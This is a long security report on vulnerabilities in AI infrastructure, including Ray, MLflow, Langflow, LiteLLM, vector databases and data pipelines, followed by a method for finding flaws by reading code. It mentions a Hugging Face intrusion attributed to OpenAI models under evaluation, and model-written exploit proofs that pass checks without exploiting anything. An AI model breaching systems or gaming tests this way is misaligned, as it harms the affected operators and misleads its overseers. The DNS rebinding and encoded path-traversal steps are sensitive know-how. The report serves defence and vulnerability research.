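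The second group first sent exposed Ray servers a small job that only contacted an address the attackers were watching, which showed them which servers would run their code. They then submitted a job that listed every machine in the cluster and used Ray's scheduler to run their software on each one, so they didn't have to break into the machines one by one, as intruders usually do. If a script failed, they could read the error message in Ray's job history and send a corrected version. Comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote the scripts. The hijacked clusters also searched the internet for more Ray servers to infect.

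To stay hidden, the attackers designed their software to use about 60% of a cluster's processing power and gave its processes names that looked like parts of Linux. Ray didn't track the mining program, so the dashboard could show a GPU as idle while the miner was using 23.9 GB of the GPU's memory. An owner is more likely to notice the miner by checking the GPU with its manufacturer's monitoring tool.

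One of the clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers could reach a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets on another company's server. They also stole database passwords from the settings of running jobs.

Every 15 minutes, infected machines fetched the latest version of the attackers' software from GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, 2025, and they moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened a new account in under two hours.

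Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims must be smaller because some of the servers were honeypots, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The programme of a June 2026 conference held by OWASP (2026) describes the campaign as still active and growing, but it gives the same figure of 230,000, so it is little help in judging whether exposure had changed since November.

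Owners could not fix this by installing an update, so they had to restrict access to the job interface themselves. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend firewall rules and a proxy that checks who sent each request before forwarding it to the dashboard. Anyscale, which develops Ray, also offers a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to outsiders.

### A web page that could reach Ray on a laptop

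Ray may be open to attack on a developer's laptop even when it is set to accept connections only from programs on the same machine. The developer's web browser is one of those programs, and it runs scripts from whatever page the developer opens.

Ray's developers tried to block jobs sent from browsers. A program that makes a web request normally sends a User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the program, and every common browser's header begins with "Mozilla". Ray refused any job whose header began that way. In a code comment, the developers called this check "very weak" but thought a browser would have trouble getting around it, because they assumed that a script on a web page couldn't change the header. The official standard lets scripts change it, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard, according to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025). Chrome had a bug that prevented the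 change, which accidentally protected its users.

A changed header was not enough by itself. Before a browser lets a page from one site send that kind of request to another site, it asks the second site for permission, and Ray would not have given it. The attacker could avoid the question with a technique called DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Browsers use the name, and not the address, to decide whether two things belong to the same site, and whoever owns a name can change its address at any time. The attack works like this:

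1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's site, or a page that shows the attacker's advertisement. The browser looks up the name of the attacker's site and gets the address of the attacker's server.
2. The attacker's DNS server marks this answer as valid for only a very short time.
3. A script on the page waits, then requests something else from the same site.
4. The browser looks up the name again. This time the attacker's DNS server gives the address of the developer's own machine.
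5. The browser sends the request to Ray on that machine. Since the name hasn't changed, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the script change the header and read the reply.

If the DNS server gives a different address in the fourth step, the same attack can reach Ray on another machine inside the company's network. Browser makers have known about DNS rebinding for 19 years, according to OSV, and have only recently started to restrict it.

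A researcher at Oligo first suggested that a script could get past the header check, and another, then at the security company Socket, added the DNS rebinding and showed that the whole attack worked. The flaw is CVE-2025-62593, and Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. According to Anyscale, the fix replaces the header check with controls on where a browser's request came from. These controls blocked requests that create or change something but not requests that delete something, so a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests with trained models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) gives version 2.54.0 as the fix.

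### Adding a login to Ray

A login is a stronger defence than trying to recognise browsers. Ray 2.52.0 introduced one that requires every user and machine in the cluster to present a secret token. Anyscale points out that a rebinding attack can still reach Ray but fails because the attacker's page cannot read or guess the token.

But Ray 2.52.0 left token authentication off by default, and this default got its own CVE (GitLab, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). The announcement may have confused people. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called the feature "opt-out", which normally means that it is on until somebody turns it off. An owner who read only the announcement could have installed the update and assumed that the cluster now required a token.

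According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for clusters that run on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. But in version 2.59, if an engineer starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists yet, Ray starts it without a login and prints an easily missed warning. Tokens never expire, and they cross the network unencrypted unless the owner sets up encryption, so Ray's developers still recommend using a private network as well.

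CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to the KEV catalog on August 17, 2026, almost nine months after the flaw became public. Federal agencies had until August 20 to install the fix or stop using the software, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. CISA doesn't publish details of how attackers use the flaws it lists, so it is unclear whether anyone has used the browser attack against a real developer.

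The one well-described attempt to exploit CVE-2025-62593 was botched. In *RondoDox Botnet*, a study from the security company Bitsight, Godinho followed a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that tried 174 different exploits against Bitsight's honeypots in less than nine months. It first tried CVE-2025-62593 on November 24, 2025, two days before the CVE appeared, so its operators must have been reading security researchers' publications. But they had set the User-Agent header to begin with "Mozilla", so a real Ray server would have refused the request. The botnet also connected to the honeypots directly, without going through anyone's browser. An attacker who can do that doesn't need DNS rebinding, so these attempts resemble ShadowRay more than an attack on a developer's laptop.

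### Files in MLflow

MLflow stores a record of each training run, along with artifacts, which are files such as charts, data samples and the finished model. It also keeps a registry of models and their versions. A company may keep its artifacts in a folder on the server, in cloud storage or at another web address, so MLflow has to accept locations in many forms, and users supply many of them. Path traversal and SSRF recur in reports about MLflow partly because many of its functions take a location as input.

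MLflow had a function for rejecting dangerous file paths by late 2023, but members of huntr found several ways around it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms* describes one, CVE-2023-6831, in the code that deletes artifacts. MLflow normalised the path, rewriting it in a standard form, before using it. A path could pass the check and then become dangerous when MLflow rewrote it, which let an attacker delete any file on the server. Another flaw, CVE-2023-6977, let attackers bypass the path check and read private files. It affected only certain operating systems, according to Protect AI (2024). Operating systems differ in how they write file paths, so writing one check that works on all of them is harder than it looks.

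A third bypass let an attacker overwrite files. This can lead to RCE if the attacker replaces a file the system relies on, such as a script that runs at login. In CVE-2024-0520, the code for handling datasets didn't sanitize the path at all, so a malicious dataset could make MLflow write a file wherever the attacker chose.

MLflow 2.9.2 fixed all of these flaws and an SSRF flaw. File-path flaws are hard to prevent one at a time because a path check works only if every function that accesses a file uses it and nothing changes the path after the check.

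### The MLflow webhook flaw

MLflow's handling of web addresses has a similar history. A webhook is a message that a program sends to a chosen web address when a particular event occurs. The furniture shop might set one up so that its chat system announces each new version of the damage model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) explains that early versions of this feature sent the message to any address the user entered, including private ones. GitLab lists version 3.9.0 as the fix, while SecurityWeek reports that version 3.10.0 added the protection that attackers later bypassed.

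That protection was a function that checked whether a webhook's address was safe. MLflow could also test a webhook by sending a sample message and showing the user the reply. The official record of CVE-2026-64849, CVE's *MLflow* (2026), lists two gaps between the check and the delivery of the message.

The first gap was that MLflow checked the address the user entered but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could enter the address of a public server that redirected MLflow to a private address inside the company's network.

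The other gap was that MLflow did two DNS lookups, one to check the name and one to send the message, without making sure that both gave the same address. An attacker who controlled the name could give a public address the first time and a private one the second. This is DNS rebinding again, but through MLflow instead of the developer's browser.

MLflow then returned the reply to whoever had requested the test, which made the flaw more useful to attackers than many other SSRF flaws. With LMDeploy, an attacker sometimes saw only error messages, but through MLflow they could read an internal service's full response. The obvious target was the cloud metadata service.

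The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3 in its CVE record. An attacker needed no account on a server with default settings, because MLflow's login is off unless the owner turns it on. With the login on, only someone with a valid account could exploit the flaw, according to the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 lists only versions from 3.3.0 onwards as affected, while the CVE record includes all versions before 3.15.0, which fixes the flaw.

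These were the main events, all in 2026. Most of the dates come from the CVE record, and the disclosure date comes from Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | GitHub reserves a CVE number for the flaw |
| August 2 | The flaw becomes public |
| August 17 | GitHub publishes the CVE record, and attacks follow within hours |
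| August 19 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |

The flaw had been public for 15 days when its CVE record appeared. News reports counted from the record when they stressed that attackers had needed only hours. Many companies learn about flaws from tools that compare their software with published CVE records, so they may not have heard about this one until August 17. Some attackers may also have started earlier without touching a honeypot.

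It's hard to say how many organisations were at risk. SecurityWeek says MLflow is downloaded more than 60 million times a month, but Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that download numbers are a poor guide to exposure. Many companies don't have a complete list of the MLflow servers that their research and engineering teams have set up, let alone know which ones are reachable from the internet.

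The damage also depends on what the stolen credentials allow. If the furniture shop's tracker has a cloud account that can read and write only one storage folder, an attacker gets the training records and saved models. If the engineers gave it an administrator's account to save time, the attacker may also get customers' data and access to the rest of the shop's cloud systems. The shop should update to 3.15.0, turn on the login, and limit the account's access to what the tracker needs. If its server was exposed before the update, it should also replace the credentials and check its cloud logs to see whether anyone else has used them.

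## How do flaws arise in data pipelines, workflow builders and gateways?

Before the furniture shop's model answers its first customer, other programs have opened thousands of files from outsiders. They download datasets, unpack archives, extract text from documents and copy it into a database. Anyone who can get a file into that collection can try to exploit a mistake in the program that opens it. A firewall doesn't help much, because the pipeline fetches the file itself.

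### Datasets and archives

Hugging Face's Datasets library used to support loading scripts, Python programs that came with a dataset and converted it to a standard form. They were useful for data in unusual formats, but they meant that opening a dataset could run its publisher's code. The library later began requiring users' permission to run the scripts, and version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for them. Publishers now have to supply the data in an ordinary format.

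Other software that processes datasets can still be vulnerable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers through the company's data-processing pipeline in July 2026, and that OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time.

Large datasets often come as archives, which Keras can download and unpack with its `get_file` function. The function checked file names before unpacking, but an archive can also contain links to other folders, and a crafted link could pass the check and still cause path traversal during unpacking (CVE-2025-12060). Keras 3.12.0 fixes this by turning on a filter in Python's unpacking code that checks each entry as it is extracted.

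### Documents, web pages and database queries

Document parsers must handle dozens of file types, some of which contain other files. Unstructured, a popular open-source parser, can read emails saved from Outlook along with their attachments. It saved each attachment under the name given in the email, which allowed path traversal (CVE-2025-64712). If the furniture shop fed its complaints inbox to a vulnerable version, anyone could have tried to exploit the flaw by emailing the shop. Version 0.18.18 fixes it.

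Many pipelines also collect web pages. LangChain's JavaScript package of community-written connectors includes a crawler that follows links from a starting page and is supposed to stay on the same site. It checked whether each new address began with the same text as the starting page's address, so a different site whose name started the same way could pass. The crawler also didn't block private addresses, so a link on a page it visited could cause SSRF (CVE-2026-26019). Version 1.1.14 compares the sites properly and blocks private addresses.

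Some of LlamaIndex's connectors for storing or retrieving documents pasted outside text straight into their database queries. CVE-2025-1793 covers the resulting SQL injection flaws in several of these connectors. In a web application that passed users' text to them, one user might have been able to read or change another's data. LlamaIndex fixed the connectors in version 0.12.28.

### Vector databases

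The shop's application can't give a model every document the company owns, so it has to find the few passages relevant to a customer's question. It converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector database stores the embeddings and finds the ones closest to the embedding of the question.

Comparing millions of lists takes a lot of arithmetic, so developers often write database software in languages that compile to native code, which the processor runs directly. Native code is fast, but in languages such as C and C++ the programmer has to manage memory by hand. One common mistake is a use-after-free, where a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who can put their own data in that memory before the program uses it again may be able to take control of the program.

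Redis, a general-purpose database written in C that can also search embeddings, had such a flaw in CVE-2025-49844. The mistake was in the code that runs users' Lua scripts, which are small programs that work inside the database, and was unrelated to embeddings. A crafted script could lead to RCE. An attacker normally needs an account to send one, but if the owner sets no password, anyone who can connect can do so. Redis 8.2.2 fixes the flaw, as do updates to older release series. Owners who can't update can instead stop untrusted users from running Lua scripts.

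Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists the Redis flaw among the first findings in the AI category of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks. At the 2026 contest, a team found a remote exploit for Chroma, a database made specifically for embeddings, although Trend Micro considered Chroma generally well hardened.

Many Chroma databases on the internet don't require a password. The stored passages may come from private documents, so an intruder can do serious damage without any exploit. The contest exploit matters more for databases that require a login, since it might get past the login and reach the machine running the database. Its details were still confidential when Trend Micro described it. The best precaution is to keep Chroma on a private network and install updates promptly.

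### Why Langflow keeps having code-execution flaws

A Langflow user builds an application by connecting boxes on a screen. One box might read a document and the next might send its text to a model. Each box, or component, is a piece of Python code, and users can edit it or write their own. If even one endpoint lets strangers do this too, an attacker can use it to submit malicious code.

In CVE-2025-3248, that endpoint was meant to check a component's code for errors. Python runs some parts of a function, such as the default values of its inputs, as soon as it processes the definition, so the check could run code that a visitor had hidden there. The endpoint required no login until version 1.3.0, according to Rapid7 (2026), and even then it still ran code from anyone who got past the login.

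Similar flaws followed in other parts of the program:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The code-checking endpoint needed no login | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The endpoint for public workflows accepted a visitor's own code | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-48519 | The feature for sharing workflows let visitors run code again | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login let strangers use the code-checking endpoint | 1.10.1 |
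| CVE-2026-19286 | A public endpoint for other AI agents lacked a safety check | 1.11.2 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Langflow didn't properly control generated code | 1.13.0 |

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* describes how researchers examined the login code, found no problems, and then turned to the endpoints that didn't use it.

Some of those endpoints have to be public. Langflow users can share a workflow as a link so that people without an account can try it. The server should run only the workflow that the owner saved, but in CVE-2026-33017 a visitor could send a different one containing their own Python code. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) described another RCE flaw in the same sharing feature.

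Automatic login undid the 2025 fix on many servers. The feature saves developers from typing a password on their own laptops, and it was on by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains that automatic login gave an administrator's token to anyone who could reach the server. A stranger could use that token to access the code-checking endpoint, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) treats the combination of automatic login and this endpoint as a separate flaw.

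Langflow also has a setting that is supposed to stop users from running their own components. IBM's *Security Bulletin*, published in August 2026, describes two ways that people with an account could get around it. The first worked because Langflow blocked changes only to a field named "code". The second worked because text that should have named a data type reached `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. Version 1.11.2 fixes both flaws.

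These cases suggest that Langflow's developers have been adding checks one route at a time. This works only if they remember every route, including new ones. It would probably be safer to send all users' code through a single check and run it in a sandbox that holds no keys.

Attackers have also used flaws that don't directly let them run code. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login screen, so the endpoint that supplies them needs no login. CVE-2026-33497 is a path traversal flaw in that endpoint that could reveal the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key can forge an administrator's token. Version 1.7.1 fixes the flaw, but the owner also has to replace the key.

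CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 IP addresses from which this attack was attempted in the second half of August, most of them rented from Amazon in Dublin. One person could have used many of them, and CrowdSec can't tell whether any attempt succeeded. The first fix compared the beginning of the file path as text, which has much the same weakness as the test in LangChain's crawler. Langflow replaced it with a proper path comparison in version 1.9.0.

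Users can also leave updates uninstalled for months. CVE-2025-34291, a failure in Langflow to check which website a browser's request came from, was fixed in December 2025. Attackers were exploiting it in May 2026, according to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026).

At least thirteen Langflow flaws have reportedly been exploited. Twelve are on the list Reiter and colleagues published in August. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported the other, CVE-2026-0768, on September 1. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), it is another case of code running during validation. Owners should move to the current release and keep the server off the open internet.

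CISA's KEV catalog still had six Langflow entries on October 30, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). That week IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed two more critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, and neither was in the catalog yet. IBM also published records for 29 other Langflow flaws in one day, which probably reflects a backlog or a thorough review more than a sudden decline in the code's quality.

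Only version 1.13.0 fixes the two critical flaws, and it turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day and still has both flaws, so owners have to check the version number.

### LiteLLM and everybody's keys

If the furniture shop pays to use models from several AI companies, it needs a secret key for each company. It could copy the keys into every application, or store them in a gateway such as LiteLLM and send all requests through it. The gateway can then set budgets and record who used what, but a thief who breaks into it can steal all the keys at once. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it sees.

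CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the code that LiteLLM used to check callers' keys. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) explains that when LiteLLM looked up a key in its database, it mixed the caller's text into the query. This check ran before a caller was authenticated, so an attacker without a valid key could potentially read or change the database behind the gateway.

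LiteLLM released the fix, version 1.83.7, before it announced the flaw, but attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of the announcement. *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice by Dholakia and Jaffer, advises owners of exposed servers to check their database's query history for signs of an attack.

CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on May 8, 2026 and gave agencies three days to act, according to NVD. LiteLLM has three entries, including those from June and September, and this one raises the catalog's total for AI tools from twelve to at least thirteen.

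The security company Check Point found two flaws in a widely used LLM gateway that anyone with an ordinary account could exploit. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes a missing permission check that let these users change the gateway's settings and make it load malicious code (CVE-2026-35029). The other flaw, a server-side request forgery (SSRF), could redirect the gateway's requests and expose the keys it sends with them (CVE-2026-59823). Version 1.83.9 includes fixes for both.

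Wiz found a mistake in how LiteLLM handled logins for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. LiteLLM accepted both its own keys and tokens issued by services such as GitHub. It opened a session for any token it didn't recognise, on the assumption that another service would check it, so any made-up token worked (CVE-2026-59822). The damage depended on the tools available. With a database tool, for example, a stranger could run queries. Wiz's honeypots recorded attacks using this flaw, and CISA has added it to the catalog.

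The other flaw Wiz found, CVE-2026-59821, was in a feature that lets administrators write Python code to filter requests. An attacker could use that code to take over the server's root account. The attacker needed an administrator's key, but 9.6% of the 3,074 public gateways that Shriki tested accepted the default key or required no key. LiteLLM has patched both flaws.

One SSRF risk remains for logged-in users because LiteLLM's maintainers don't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability. Owners can reduce the risk by replacing the default key, removing unneeded accounts and limiting which addresses the gateway can contact.

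On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, as an official update. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026), traces the attack to May, when somebody accidentally published a key to one of the company's internal tools. Staff deleted the file containing it within about three hours but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key in October to get control of the project's code repositories before publishing the malicious version.

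The compromised LiteLLM release was on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, for about two hours. It was downloaded about 49,000 times in that period, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, though automated systems may account for many of the downloads. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Anyone who ran that version should remove it and replace every credential the machine could reach.

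### When software runs what a model writes

Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain had a feature that asked the model to turn a maths question into Python code and then ran it. A user could word the question so that the model wrote a harmful command instead (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain replaced full Python with numexpr, a library for numerical calculations. But numexpr used Python's `eval()` internally, and a crafted formula could still run code until numexpr 2.8.5 added a check.

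LlamaIndex had a similar problem with a feature for asking questions about tables. Its developers first tried to restrict what the Python code generated by the model could do, but researchers bypassed the restrictions (CVE-2024-3098). Version 0.10.24 fixed that bypass. Both projects eventually moved features like these into separate packages marked experimental.

Database queries are harder still to check, because a query for another customer's orders is valid SQL. The usual fix for SQL injection doesn't help when the model writes the whole query. The database has to restrict access, through an account that can read only what the current user is allowed to see.

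Many applications now use tool calling instead. The shop's developer writes a function that looks up an order, and the model only chooses the function and supplies an order number. The function can then check that the order belongs to the customer asking. Some jobs, such as analysing a spreadsheet, need new code, which developers can run in a sandbox with no keys and no network access.

The old design still appears in new products. Langflow has an assistant that uses a model to write components, and before version 1.9.0 it ran the generated code on the server while validating it, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873*. Someone who could influence the model's output could therefore run code on the server. In October 2026 IBM disclosed another flaw in the same assistant, CVE-2026-110193, which let a user with few privileges run system commands and is fixed in version 1.13.0.

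## How does a researcher find a flaw by reading the code?

A researcher reading code looks for a path from data an outsider controls to an operation that can do harm. The point where the data enters the program is called the source, and the dangerous operation is called the sink. In the LMDeploy flaw, the source was the image URL in a user's request, and the sink was the function that downloaded the image. No code between the two blocked URLs that pointed to private addresses.

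The work usually follows this order, though researchers often go back a step when they learn something new:

| Step | What the researcher has afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a project and read its security policy and past advisories | An idea of what the maintainers count as a flaw and where they have made mistakes before |
| 2. Run the program in an isolated lab | A copy that can break without hurting anyone |
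| 3. List entry points and trust boundaries | The sources |
| 4. List dangerous operations | The sinks |
| 5. Trace sources to sinks | A few suspected flaws |
| 6. Try each one with a small, harmless proof | A flaw that others can reproduce, or a suspicion to drop |
| 7. Rate the severity for a realistic installation | A report that the maintainers can prioritise |

### Choosing a project

In *Unlocking Bug Bounty Success*, Dan McInerney advises bounty hunters to study one project deeply before trying others. This makes sense because some flaws involve two distant parts of a program. For example, Wiz's attack on Triton combined an error message with a feature for sharing pictures. Someone skimming the code would probably have seen nothing wrong with either.

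In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe how their company, FuzzingLabs, chose among six AI targets for that year's Pwn2Own contest. The team considered how complex the code was, how much of it outsiders could reach, how carefully the developers had tested it, how much damage a flaw could do, and how easily they could run each program on their own machines. They started with Ollama and Triton. Ollama was very easy to run, and they had found seven flaws in it over the previous few months. Triton was attractive because it loads models from outsiders and has several backends that check their input in different ways.

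A researcher can read the project's security policy to learn which reports the maintainers will accept. Ray's developers, for instance, don't consider it a flaw that anyone who can reach certain ports can run code. Past advisories show which parts of the program have been hard to get right. Gradio's list has a fix for its file-serving route in June 2023 and another in December, so a researcher might well start there.

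### An isolated copy

Anyone can run their own copy of an open-source program. Many researchers use Docker, which runs a program in a container with its own files and network settings. Marcello Salvati's introduction to Docker for bounty hunters is on a blog now run by Palo Alto Networks. The test setup should hold invented data and no real keys, and only the researcher's machine should be able to connect to it. If the program makes outgoing requests, the researcher can set up a second container to receive them.

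It helps to save the exact version of the program and every library it uses. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, collected 1,159 tested exploits for flaws in JavaScript packages. For 37 of the advisories they started from, the vulnerable version had disappeared from the public package site. They also found that setting up a test now takes more work. The median exploit from 2026 had 27 lines of setup, such as starting a server or filling a database, compared with seven or eight in 2021 and 2022. The attack itself took only seven lines.

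Researchers should test only systems that they own or have permission to test. An Ollama server that accepts requests from strangers still belongs to someone else, and trying an attack on it can be a crime even if nothing breaks. The same applies to logging in with a key that someone published by accident, or downloading a company's files to show that it is possible. A bounty for flaws in a program doesn't normally give anyone permission to attack the people who use it. A researcher can estimate how many servers are affected by comparing version numbers, as Wang and colleagues did, without trying the flaw on any of them.

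### Listing sources and sinks

Documentation and code reveal most of the entry points, but running the program can show that some accept more than they appear to. In *CodeQL zero to hero part 4*, Sylwia Budzynska of GitHub Security Lab describes testing this on small Gradio applications. One had a slider for choosing a number from 2 to 20. Budzynska sent the word "high", and the application accepted it. An error appeared only later, when the application's code tried to convert the word to a whole number. The slider's limits existed only in the browser, so an attacker could send anything.

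This checklist covers the main sources and sinks in the three kinds of code that this report has described:

| Kind of code | Sources | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Request fields; links to pictures; uploaded pictures, videos and model files; model names; replies from model registries; messages on internal sockets | Unpickling; outgoing requests; media decoders; copying into a fixed amount of memory; system commands; chat-template rendering; detailed error messages |
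| Training and experiment tracking | Submitted jobs; requests from browsers; artifact names and locations; webhook addresses; saved models; settings files | Starting jobs; calling functions on other machines; unpickling; reading, writing and deleting files; outgoing requests; importing a function named in a file |
| Data pipelines and workflow builders | Datasets; archives and the names inside them; documents and attachments; crawled pages and redirects; users' components; a model's output | Unpacking archives; writing files; database queries; outgoing requests; `eval()` and system commands; template rendering |

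Replies from other servers are easy to overlook as untrusted input, because the program itself requested them. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found that Ollama would read a model registry's reply without limiting its size, so a malicious registry could use up the machine's memory. A size limit fixes this class of flaw, and operators can also restrict downloads to registries they trust. Several model file formats, including `.keras` and `.nemo`, are ordinary archives under another name, so every file name inside them is also untrusted input.

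McInerney suggests starting with the riskiest parts of the code, which are file uploads and downloads, login code and, in languages such as C and C++, memory management. McInerney used this approach to find a flaw in MLflow, concentrating on the functions that handle artifacts.

Tracing backwards from the sinks is often quicker, because a program usually has far fewer dangerous operations than inputs. The researcher finds each place where the code unpickles something, for example, and works out where the bytes came from. In the SGLang image-generation code that Orca Security traced, the surrounding code caught errors only after unpickling, when an attacker's code would already have run. So the researcher has to note whether a check exists and whether it runs before the dangerous operation.

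### A worked example

Suppose an experiment tracker lets users download charts from their training runs. The made-up Python function below takes a file name from the web address. Characters in a web address can be written as a percent sign followed by a code, so `%2e` means a full stop. `unquote` turns these codes back into ordinary characters.

```python
FOLDER = "/srv/artifacts"

def download(raw_name):
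    name = unquote(raw_name)
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The source is `raw_name` and the sink is `open`. If a user asks for `loss.png`, the function returns `/srv/artifacts/loss.png`, as it should. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so `../private/note.txt` leads to `/srv/private/note.txt`, outside the artifacts folder. A name that begins with a slash can also lead outside the artifacts folder because, as GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* explains, `os.path.join` discards the folder when the name is already a full path.

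A developer who receives a report about the two dots might add a check at the top:

```python
def download(raw_name):
    if ".." in raw_name or raw_name.startswith("/"):
        raise ValueError("Name not allowed")
    name = unquote(raw_name)
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

This stops both of the names above. But an attacker can write the dots as codes, and the function then handles the name like this:

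| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The check sees no dots and accepts the name | `%2e%2e/private/note.txt` |
| `unquote` decodes it | `../private/note.txt` |
| `os.path.join` adds the folder | `/srv/artifacts/../private/note.txt` |
| The system opens the file | `/srv/private/note.txt` |

The fix fails because the function checks one piece of text and uses another. MITRE catalogues this mistake as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". Canonicalizing a path means putting it in its final, standard form. MLflow made a similar mistake when it rewrote a path after checking it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists another example from August 2026, CVE-2026-67448. The program checked the raw web address but used the decoded one to choose what to run, so an attacker could skip the check by encoding a single letter. Version 1.30.6 of the program fixes the flaw.

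Moving the check below `unquote` would stop this attack, but the function would still depend on the developer thinking of every dangerous spelling. Deleting each `../` from the name is worse, because the remaining characters can form a new one. GitHub's documentation gives the example of `.../...//`, which becomes `../`.

A sound fix works out where the path leads and then checks the destination:

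```python
FOLDER = Path("/srv/artifacts").resolve()

def download(raw_name):
    name = unquote(raw_name)
    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise ValueError("Name not allowed")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The function now decodes the name once. `resolve` removes the dots and follows any links to other folders, `is_relative_to` checks that the result is inside the artifacts folder, and the last line opens the same path that the function checked. If the web framework has already decoded the name, the developer should leave out `unquote`, since decoding twice can cause other problems.

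The code must compare the paths folder by folder. Comparing them as plain text would accept `/srv/artifacts-private/note.txt`, because it begins with the same characters as the permitted folder. The example labeled "GOOD" in GitHub's documentation has this weakness, because it compares the beginning of the path as text and the permitted folder's name doesn't end with a slash.

A check can also stop working when the programming language changes. On Windows, Python 3.13 stopped treating a path that begins with a single slash as a full path. Snyk's *gradio@6.5.0 vulnerabilities* describes a path traversal flaw in a Gradio function that relied on Python's test for full paths. Corgea lists the flaw as affecting Windows with Python 3.13 or later. The sound fix above doesn't depend on that test because it checks only the destination. Owners should install a current release of Gradio.

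Even the sound version doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see this chart, so the tracker needs a separate permission check. An attacker who can replace a file with a link just after the path check could also get around the sound version. A tracker can avoid most of these problems by giving each artifact a random number and looking up the path in its own database.

### A harmless proof and a realistic severity

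A flaw that looks convincing in the code may not be real, perhaps because the web framework rejects the dangerous name before it reaches the function. The researcher therefore tests the suspicion in the lab. For the invented tracker, the researcher could create a text file containing a random phrase just outside the artifacts folder, request it through the download function, and see whether the phrase comes back. That would be enough to test for the flaw, so the researcher doesn't need to read a password file.

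A badly designed proof can succeed when there is no flaw. To prevent this, Afonso and colleagues split each proof into four phases: preparation, attack, check and cleanup. The attacker's data must travel from a source to a sink, and the attack must have an effect that the check can observe. The check must fail if it runs before the attack. Neither the attack nor the check can use any ability that would produce the effect directly. In a path traversal proof, for example, neither can open the secret file directly. These rules matter more now that language models write many of the proofs, since a model may pass the test without exploiting anything.

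The researcher can also use the same proof to test a fix, but should try several variations of it, because a fix that blocks one may not block the others. Against the first fix to the tracker, for example, the plain name would fail but the encoded one would still work.

Severity depends on who can reach the flaw and what they gain. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network read private files would typically score 7.5. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score falls to 6.5. The furniture shop's tracker is on a private network and holds little besides charts, so the practical risk might be lower still. The risk would be much higher on a public server where the same process can read cloud keys.

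How an attacker reaches a flaw also affects its severity. Orca Security scored SGLang's two network flaws 9.8 but the crash-record flaw 7.8, because that one works only if somebody opens a malicious file.

Flaws in Gradio are harder to rate because people use it in many ways. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) notes that an application may be local or shared, with or without a login, and may be part of another website. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* groups the audit's findings by such situations. One finding, rated low, was that users could submit a value that wasn't on a drop-down menu. This is harmless if the application only displays the value, but it could be severe if a developer assumed the value came from the menu and put it into a system command. Gradio 5.0 rejects values that aren't on the menu.

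### Tracing data with CodeQL and Semgrep

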